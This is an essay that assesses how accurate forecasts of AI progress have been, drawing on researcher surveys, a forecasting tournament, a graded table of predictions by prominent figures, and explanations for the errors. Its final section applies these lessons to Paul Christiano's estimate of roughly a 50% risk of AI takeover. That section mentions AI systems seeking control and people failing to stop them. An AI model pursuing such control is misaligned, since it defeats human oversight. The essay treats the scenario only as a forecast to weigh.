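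In the same survey, however, the predicted dates for several individual tasks moved earlier. The median date for a *New York Times* bestseller written by AI was 2034. Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the corresponding date from 2016, whereas Grace and colleagues had published 2049, apparently because the two groups combined the individual answers differently. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that analysts have to make such choices twice, when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they merge the curves; a single published year doesn't show either choice.

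The predicted date changed most in 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a date of 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, restates that date as 2060 and gives a new one of 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which could justify a large revision. The organisers also widened the survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, so part of the shift may come from asking different people.

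The 2024 round of the survey had 1,580 respondents. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". Surveyed researchers have still tended to give later dates than other forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on growth in computing power, in the 2030s.

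### Every task, but not every job

The two columns of dates are inconsistent. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. But respondents predicted that all occupations would become automatable 77 years after all tasks in the 2016 survey, and 69 years after in the 2023 survey.

Different people answered the two versions, so few individuals contradicted themselves. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 774 people gave the date for occupations. But the organisers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

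The question about full automation of labour counts an occupation as automatable when machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone builds them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nonetheless attributes the later date to economics, on the grounds that full automation also requires deployment. Some respondents may have had deployment in mind anyway, since people often conflate feasibility with deployment.

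The answers about single jobs suggest another explanation. In 2016, researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to outdo people at every task in 74 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. "Every task" includes AI research, so the contradiction appears even with a single occupation. Respondents probably thought of machine intelligence in the abstract when they read "every task", and of a colleague's working day when they read "AI researcher". Those who got the version about occupations also had to name a job they expected to be among the last automated, just before they estimated when all jobs would be, which would have brought the hardest cases to mind.

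Nobody knows which wording better reflects what researchers believe. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. Quoting 2047 as the field's forecast relies on the version of the question that gives the earlier answer.

Smaller changes in wording also changed the predictions. In 2016, people asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving typically said 40 years ahead. People asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years typically said 30%. Levermore found a similar gap for AI producing a song good enough to reach the American top forty. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within ten years when asked for a year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. In 2019, asking for a year produced predicted waits 57% shorter than asking for a probability. Grace and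 colleagues averaged the results of the two methods because nobody knew which was more accurate.

### Researchers and superforecasters

Unlike surveys, which pay people for their time, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer and autumn of 2022 rewarded accuracy. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects, and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

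On AI both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
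| Top score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the Brier penalty was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, where 1 is the worst possible. The specialists' knowledge made their forecast more accurate, but not enough to help someone planning for 2025.

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four surprises, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed every one. The superforecasters were as accurate as the specialists across the 38 questions, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain their trouble with AI. They seem to have relied on how slowly technology usually changes, which was a poor guide in this field.

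*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the AI specialists, of whom only nine answered. The 90% confidence interval was 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the specialists, so the 14-year gap between the medians is small compared with the uncertainty.

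In a newer project, the institute regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Wide disagreement among experts and each expert's own high uncertainty contributed about equally to the spread of the forecasts. Nearly all the forecasts were far milder than the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

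The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI settled two of them in 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. As a forecast for 2040, 60% was reasonable, with a penalty of 0.16. But spread evenly over fifteen years, it is only about 6% a year, so the typical expert would have thought a solution by the end of 2026 very unlikely.

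### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the same panel, looked back over 18 months of forecasts to compare superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Many of the forecasts came from the panel. He also used a survey of researchers, projections of company revenue and his own article from March 2025.

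| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
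| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium one | Median researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, which was also far too low. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

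The table supports his main point, that people expected too little of AI over this period. The size of the errors on mathematics and code is hard to explain any other way. His ranking of the groups is less well supported. Company leaders mostly made loose public remarks, while the others gave numerical answers to set questions, so the forecasts are not directly comparable. He also chose which forecasts to include and graded his own along with the rest.

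His rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. The rule fails for the best-known example, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, unless Amodei meant only Anthropic's code.

Eighteen months is also a short time, and progress was unusually fast. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and that his numbers often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. If progress had slowed, the cautious forecasts would have looked sensible. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that large effects haven't appeared. He may have been too bold only about revenue, since he expected leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

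### Who answers

The response rate to Grace and colleagues' survey was about 20% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and that a larger survey by another group had a response rate of 4%.

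That dispute is mainly about the questions on danger. For dates, the known bias is toward later forecasts. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a perfectly representative survey would probably have given a somewhat earlier date than 2047.

The surveys are weaker evidence about famous researchers. In 2016, respondents had an average of about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500 for people who didn't reply, and had spent fewer years in the field. Some 82% of respondents worked in universities, where they were less likely to see what the leading companies were about to release. The survey took about 12 minutes, and only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI might arrive. Hinton, Legg and Amodei have all thought about this far more than most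 respondents had.

Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years in the field predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence. The country where researchers had studied mattered much more, as the median forecast was 28 years for those from Chinese universities and 76 years for those from American ones.

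## Which errors recur, and what explains them

The surveyed researchers were too hopeful about robots and far too cautious about mathematics. Famous researchers' predictions also err in both directions, depending largely on the subject. The table lists the main predictions. Most are promises that something will happen by a certain date, and the rest are doubts that it will. A prediction counts as too late if the event came a year or more before the stated date. A plus sign means the error is at least as large as the number shown.

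| Speaker and year | Prediction | Kind | Deadline | Grade | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | A "proto-AGI" that learns nearly everything | Capability | End of 2019 | Met late | Too early, 2½ years |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Understanding a funny photograph is far off | Capability (doubt) | None | Cannot be graded | Leans too late |
| Ng, 2014 | Half of searches by speech or image | Deployment | September 2019 | Missed | Too early, 7+ years |
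| Hinton, 2014 | Telling the story of a video | Capability | November 2019 | Met late | Too early, 4 years |
| Ng, 2016 | Commercial self-driving cars | Deployment | March 2019 | Met late | Too early, 3½ years |
| Ng, 2016 | Mass-produced self-driving cars | Deployment | March 2021 | Missed | Too early, 5½+ years |
| Ng, 2016 | Automating one-second tasks | Capability | "Near future" | Cannot be graded | – |
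| Hinton, 2016 | Reading scans better than radiologists | Capability | 2021 | Met late | Too early, 5 years |
| Hinton, 2016 | Radiologists stop reading scans | Deployment | 2021 | Missed | Too early, 5+ years |
| Hinton, 2016 | No need for new radiologists | Displacement | 2021 | Missed | Too early, 5+ years |
| Chollet, 2017 | No code from a product description | Capability (doubt) | Never | Missed | Too late |
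| Szegedy, 2019 | Matching the best mathematicians | Capability | 2029 | Met | Too late, 3 years |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | MATH score still below 50% | Capability (doubt) | June 2025 | Missed | Too late, 3 years |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text won't teach that objects move with tables | Capability (doubt) | Never | Missed | Too late |
| Szegedy, 2022 | Matching the best mathematicians | Capability | 2026 | Met | None |
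| Hinton, 2023 | Matching radiologists | Capability | 2033 to 2038 | Met, for abdominal CT | Too late, 7+ years |
| LeCun, 2024 | Limits of LLMs and of video generation | Capability (doubt) | None, or "next few years" | Cannot be graded | – |
| Chollet, 2024 | OpenAI's o3 under 30% on the next ARC test | Capability (doubt) | 2025 | Met | None |
| LeCun, 2025 | LLMs no longer central to AI systems | Deployment (doubt) | January 2030 | Not yet due | – |
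| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Deployment | September 2025 | Missed | Too early, 1+ years |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Deployment | March 2026 | Missed | Too early, 9+ months |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go | Displacement | May 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An automated research intern | Capability | September 2026 | Cannot be graded | – |
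| Amodei, 2026 | Most or all of a software engineer's work | Capability | January 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| Hinton, 2026 | Surpassing the best mathematicians | Capability | 2036 | Met | Too late, 9½ years |
| Legg, Hinton, Amodei, Hassabis and Christiano, 2011 to 2026 | Human-level AI or better | Capability | 2027 to 2044 | Not yet due | – |

### The count

Eighteen of these predictions have turned out clearly enough to count.

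| Kind and period | Too early | Too late | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, before 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability, since 2020 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment, before 2020 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment, since 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement, before 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 2 |

All seven predictions about deployment and jobs were too early, while those about capability erred in both directions. Eight of the ten predictions made before 2020 were too early, compared with two of the eight made since. This is partly because the subjects changed. Half of the earlier predictions were about deployment or jobs, but only a quarter of the later ones were.

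The result for capability depends on some doubtful grades. A lenient grader might accept Hinton's ten-year date for scans and a 2019 system that could describe a simple cooking video. One capability claim would then be too early, six too late and four about right. A strict grader might not accept abdominal scans as the whole of radiology, or problem-solving as the whole of mathematics. Four claims would then be "not yet due", three too early, three too late and one right. Neither grader would change the grades for the seven claims about deployment and jobs.

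The comparison is also biased, because all four doubts in the count are about capability, and a doubt can prove right or too late but not too early. Comparing only the promises is fairer. AI has now done what all seven capability promises described, though three came true late. Only one of the seven promises about deployment and jobs has come true, and it was also late. Even this comparison favours capability, because four of the capability promises have deadlines still ahead (one is only a few weeks away) and are counted only because AI met them early. Without those four, three out of three capability promises have come true, against one out of seven for deployment and jobs.

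That is a large difference, but three men (Ng, Hinton and Amodei) made all seven predictions about deployment and jobs, and each man's predictions tend to be all right or all wrong. If each man had an even chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in eight. The results also depend on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks "the loudest public predictions", had settled five by August and found one correct, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. Two of the four wrong predictions were by Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, neither of whom became known for research. Without those two, the score would be one in three.

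### The pattern in other forecasts

Forecasts that weren't selected for being famous provide a better test. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a prize tournament on AI progress, and an analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated most other measures, such as computing power and the number of papers. That fits the pattern, although the analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

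Karpathy had underestimated progress on a benchmark before his post on the Obama photograph. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he discussed a test in which the best program sorted about 80% of tiny pictures correctly into ten categories. He thought it would be hard to do better and put the limit at perhaps 85 to 90%. Four years later the best score was 95%, and he added a note that his prediction was "way off". Planned Obsolescence made a similar mistake in January 2026. Its forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could handle was clearly too low by early March.

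Forecasts for 2025 fit less well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

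The strongest evidence that deployment doesn't always come later than predicted is revenue, which depends on use and grew faster than forecasters expected in both 2025 and 2026. Deployment may be slower when more parties have to approve it. Anyone with a credit card can start using a chatbot or a coding agent, whereas a hospital needs regulators, insurers and doctors to accept software that signs reports. Ng's forecast about speech searches doesn't fit this explanation, because people didn't need anyone's approval to search by voice and still preferred to type.

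Discounting every AI prediction by the same amount would therefore be a mistake. In October 2025 Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, partly because he had watched other people's predictions for some 15 years. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said the remaining problems were solvable but hard, and that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". Learning from past predictions is sensible, but his own record of predicting capability would suggest an earlier date.

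### Mistaking a task for a job

Hinton's advice about radiologists treated a job as if it were a single task. *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, looks at what radiologists do and lists five roles that humans would keep in the short and medium term even if software could diagnose. These include choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, and overruling the software when a doctor has information the software lacks. Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, gives the example of accountants. People expected spreadsheets to replace them in the 1990s, but accountants ended up doing less arithmetic and more advising.

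Szegedy avoided this mistake by predicting only that machines would solve problems. A forecast that they would replace mathematicians would have fared much worse. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

But this explanation covers few of the early promises. Driving a taxi is close to a single task, and Ng's predicted dates for self-driving cars were still wrong. It also isn't the main reason that radiologists still read scans, since hospitals never handed that task to software. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and argues that their survival should make other workers more confident. But their survival is weak evidence, because they have hardly been exposed to software as general as RADAR, which didn't appear until 2026.

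The argument also works best when AI masters tasks one at a time. If a job has ten tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each by some date, the chance that it masters all ten is only 35% if the chances are independent. With a general model they aren't independent, because an improvement that lets it do one task often lets it do others. Herpfer thinks most jobs are "reasonably safe" in the medium run only if AGI doesn't arrive.

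### Reading a test score as readiness

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, make the best case for this explanation in Normal Tech's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* Engineers in most industries expect a product to take five or ten years to go from successful prototype to mass market. Machine learning developed in online advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do almost no harm, so its researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a program did well on a benchmark. Baidu's cars fit the five-to-ten-year timetable, with more than six and a half years between the 30-kilometre test drive and the first paid rides with no staff on board.

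Coding agents reached customers much faster than driverless taxis did. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months. A programmer can test an agent's work and throw it away if it fails, which a passenger in a taxi can't do. The delay in reaching customers therefore seems to depend on how serious a mistake would be and who can catch it before it does harm.

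Nor does overrating benchmarks explain why so many people expected benchmark scores to rise slowly. Todd offers a reason from his own mistakes. He hadn't fully appreciated that, on a curve of steady exponential growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year, and adds two points for each of the next three years, expects 10%. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, so extrapolating it for too long produces the opposite error.)

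### Deep learning's past victories

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these errors mainly by the field's history. Neural network researchers spent decades hearing that their method couldn't work, though a 1986 paper in *Nature* already contained nearly all of the core ideas. Then faster computers and more data proved the sceptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say this left researchers with a "central dogma" that any new problem needs only enough training examples, and a habit of treating doubters as uninformed outsiders. Researchers therefore overlooked the differences between perceiving something (such as a face in a photograph), making a judgement, and predicting what people will do. They also came to regard doctors and social workers as people who label data, which the two compare to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers.

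The extrapolation from photographs to all of radiology fits this account closely. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay about how far to trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on AI's dangers, adds another reason for caution. The three deserve credit for persisting with neural networks when few others did. But they chose neural networks largely for their resemblance to the brain, which according to the essay is probably not why the networks work so well. If so, the researchers' success is weaker evidence of good judgement about what comes next. A commenter doubted this, since the brain's design may have led them to the right features.

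The argument looks weaker now than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it. Their essay had appeared by 19 September 2022, when ArnoldIT's *Techno-Confidence* (2022) discussed it, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of AGI had "lost touch with reality", and declined to argue with the belief that existing methods needed only more hardware. Since then, networks of the same general kind have learned to write programs and prove famous theorems. This took new training methods as well as more hardware, but the belief that deep learning is a general method was a better guide to capability than the essay allowed. The essay also called language a narrow, well-defined domain like chess. One reader objected to this at the time, and the most general systems so far have come out of work on language.

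Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that deep learning was more general than earlier methods and that researchers had got far by building bigger networks. They later corrected their account of what researchers believed about predicting the future. AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, doesn't refute their claim that AI is poor at forecasting crime or job performance. Past successes alone also can't explain the direction of the errors, since LeCun shared in those successes and his errors came from too much doubt.

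Outsiders have been no better at predicting AI's capabilities. Gary Marcus argued in a March 2022 article that deep learning was hitting a wall. When he graded it in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the article had been about the obstacles to general intelligence. He could fairly point out that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. But he later called a forecast by Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy", and Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success with open mathematical problems.

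Experts in the affected field can also underestimate how quickly AI will progress. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet a colleague that AI had only a 25% chance of writing a paper as good as the best mathematicians' by 2030. New Scientist (2026) reports that within a year he expected to lose. Radiologists could have told Hinton what their job involves, but mathematicians had no special knowledge of how fast the models would improve.

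### Commercial interest

Ng's dates for self-driving cars were also those of his employer, Baidu, whose chief financial officer called them "our goal" in Fortune (2016). Goals are supposed to be demanding, and even a well-run company may miss half of them, so someone who reports a goal as a "best guess" will often be wrong.

In at least one case, the forecaster with a commercial interest was closer to the truth. Robin Li of Baidu said in March 2018 that driverless cars were three to five years away, contradicting China's information technology minister. According to *China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'* (2018), the minister, who was not selling cars, had said eight to ten years because of security concerns. Baidu's paid driverless service began four years and five months after Li's forecast, within his range. The minister may still prove closer if the forecast meant cars on ordinary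 roads throughout the country.

Commercial interest doesn't explain Hinton's claims about radiologists, which advertised no product of his own. Company leaders' forecasts were also more accurate than those of superforecasters in Todd's comparison. Anyone who ignored people with something to sell would have missed some of the better forecasts of the past two years.

### Loyalty to a method

LeCun, who doubts LLMs, is the leading advocate of a rival design. Hinton has also had strong preferences among methods. In 2014 he was working on "capsules", groups of artificial neurons meant to resemble columns in the brain's cortex. Image-recognition networks had a standard step called pooling, which discards some detail about where things are. Hinton called pooling a big mistake and said "the fact that it works so well is a disaster" (quoted in KDnuggets). Networks that use pooling went on to many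 more successes.

Researchers who know one approach deeply see the faults of rival approaches clearly but may miss how easily others can fix them. That could explain why LeCun underestimated what models could learn from text. It can't explain Steinhardt's error, since he had no rival method to defend when he underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark by three years. Commitment to an approach also sometimes helps a forecaster, as with Szegedy, whose forecast for mathematics came from the research programme he was promoting.

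Researchers can also change their minds. Chollet changed his as soon as he saw o3's results. In 2022, Hinton was still looking for a more brainlike way to train networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* traces his alarm about superintelligence to that work, which convinced him that ordinary backpropagation was better.

### Speaking to persuade

Most of these predictions came from talks and interviews, and few included a probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting since the 1980s, says the best way to get media attention as an expert is to "claim to know more than you do" (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). An editor will probably invite a guest who predicts a coup over one who expects things to stay the same.

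Some speakers also want their listeners to act. In the strategy+business interview, Ng raised possible job losses among medical imaging specialists and America's 3.5 million truck drivers because few people had begun to plan for them. He gave no date, and a vague warning was enough for his purpose. Hinton's "stop training radiologists now" was also a call to action, and it would have lost most of its force if he had instead given a 60% chance within five years.

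This explains the certainty of the famous remarks better than it explains their mistakes. Ng hedged his forecast for cars, but it still failed. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a reason to be accurate and stated careful probabilities, which made their errors measurable, yet they gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock's research is the best-known evidence on how well experts predict. He followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about 20 years and collected more than 82,000 forecasts, according to WNYC Studios. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. When they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

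In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that experts barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one in three chance, and lost to a simple rule that the recent past will continue. They still did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and Collins warns against the popular summary that experts are useless. Knowing a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The worst forecasters were "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. "Foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily, did better. When events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%.

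Several of these findings seem to apply to AI. Tetlock's experts often defended a failed forecast as a near miss, but few excused a rival's failed forecast the same way. In 2025 Hinton said he had been wrong about radiologists on timing but not on direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That defense is fair for reading scans, because the change he predicted did happen. But anyone who accepts it from Hinton should also accept it from Amodei if AI is writing 90% of the world's code in 2028.

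Tetlock also says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. This could explain the table without distinguishing between kinds of prediction, because most of its promises about deployment looked ahead five years or less. Steinhardt's forecast is a counterexample because it expected too little change over only four years. The 2026 forecasts that events overtook within months are also counterexamples.

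The comparison with political experts has two limits. Specialists in Tetlock's study did no better in their own field, whereas AI specialists beat superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. And nobody can measure the calibration of a researcher who has made only a handful of public predictions, even if each comes with a probability. Suppose an expert gives five predictions a 90% chance each, but is really right 70% of the time. The expert still has a 53% chance of getting at least four right, compared with 92% for someone who really is right 90% of the time, so a good score on five predictions is weak evidence that a forecaster's confidence is justified.

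Tetlock found that when he averaged the forecasts within each group, hedgehogs were about as accurate as foxes, because hedgehogs with opposite ideas made opposite mistakes. Averaging Amodei's and LeCun's expectations may therefore work better than choosing between them. Averaging wouldn't have helped with the 2022 benchmarks, because nearly everybody underestimated the results.

### Reading a new prediction

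Paul Christiano warned that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

1. Separate what AI must be able to do from what else must happen. Christiano's warning requires superintelligence, which is a matter of capability. It also requires that the systems seek control and that people fail to stop them. The record gives little reason to discount the capability part merely because it sounds extreme. It contains nothing comparable to the rest.

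2. Ask whose agreement the prediction needs. Hospitals and regulators delayed Hinton's and Ng's predictions by years. An AI company can use a new model internally without asking anyone outside, so that kind of delay offers less protection here.

3. Write down the probability and the conditions. Christiano states both, which most of the speakers in the table didn't. A reader who repeats "even odds of takeover" without "if development continues as fast as possible" is reporting a different forecast.

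4. Look up the speaker's earlier numbers. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and 8% for winning gold. It won gold in 2025, for a Brier penalty of 0.85. It didn't solve the hardest problem as he had defined it, so his penalty there was only 0.0016. (In 2024 AI did solve problem 6, usually the hardest, but under his rules problem 3 counted that year.) His large error was to expect too little of AI, so he has no record of crying wolf about capability, though one bet is slight evidence.

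5. Consider the speaker's interests, but don't stop there. Christiano runs an organisation that works on controlling AI, and alarm makes such work seem more valuable. He also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and asking AI companies to stop improving their algorithms hardly helps OpenAI's business.

6. Judge the advice separately from the date. Training radiologists was worth doing even if Hinton was right about the software, because he might have been wrong about when. Christiano wants governments to slow AI down. If he is too early, a slowdown costs some years of medical and economic progress. If he is right and nobody acts, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Someone who thinks the risk is 5%, not 50%, could therefore still agree with much of his advice, provided that a slowdown would actually reduce the risk.
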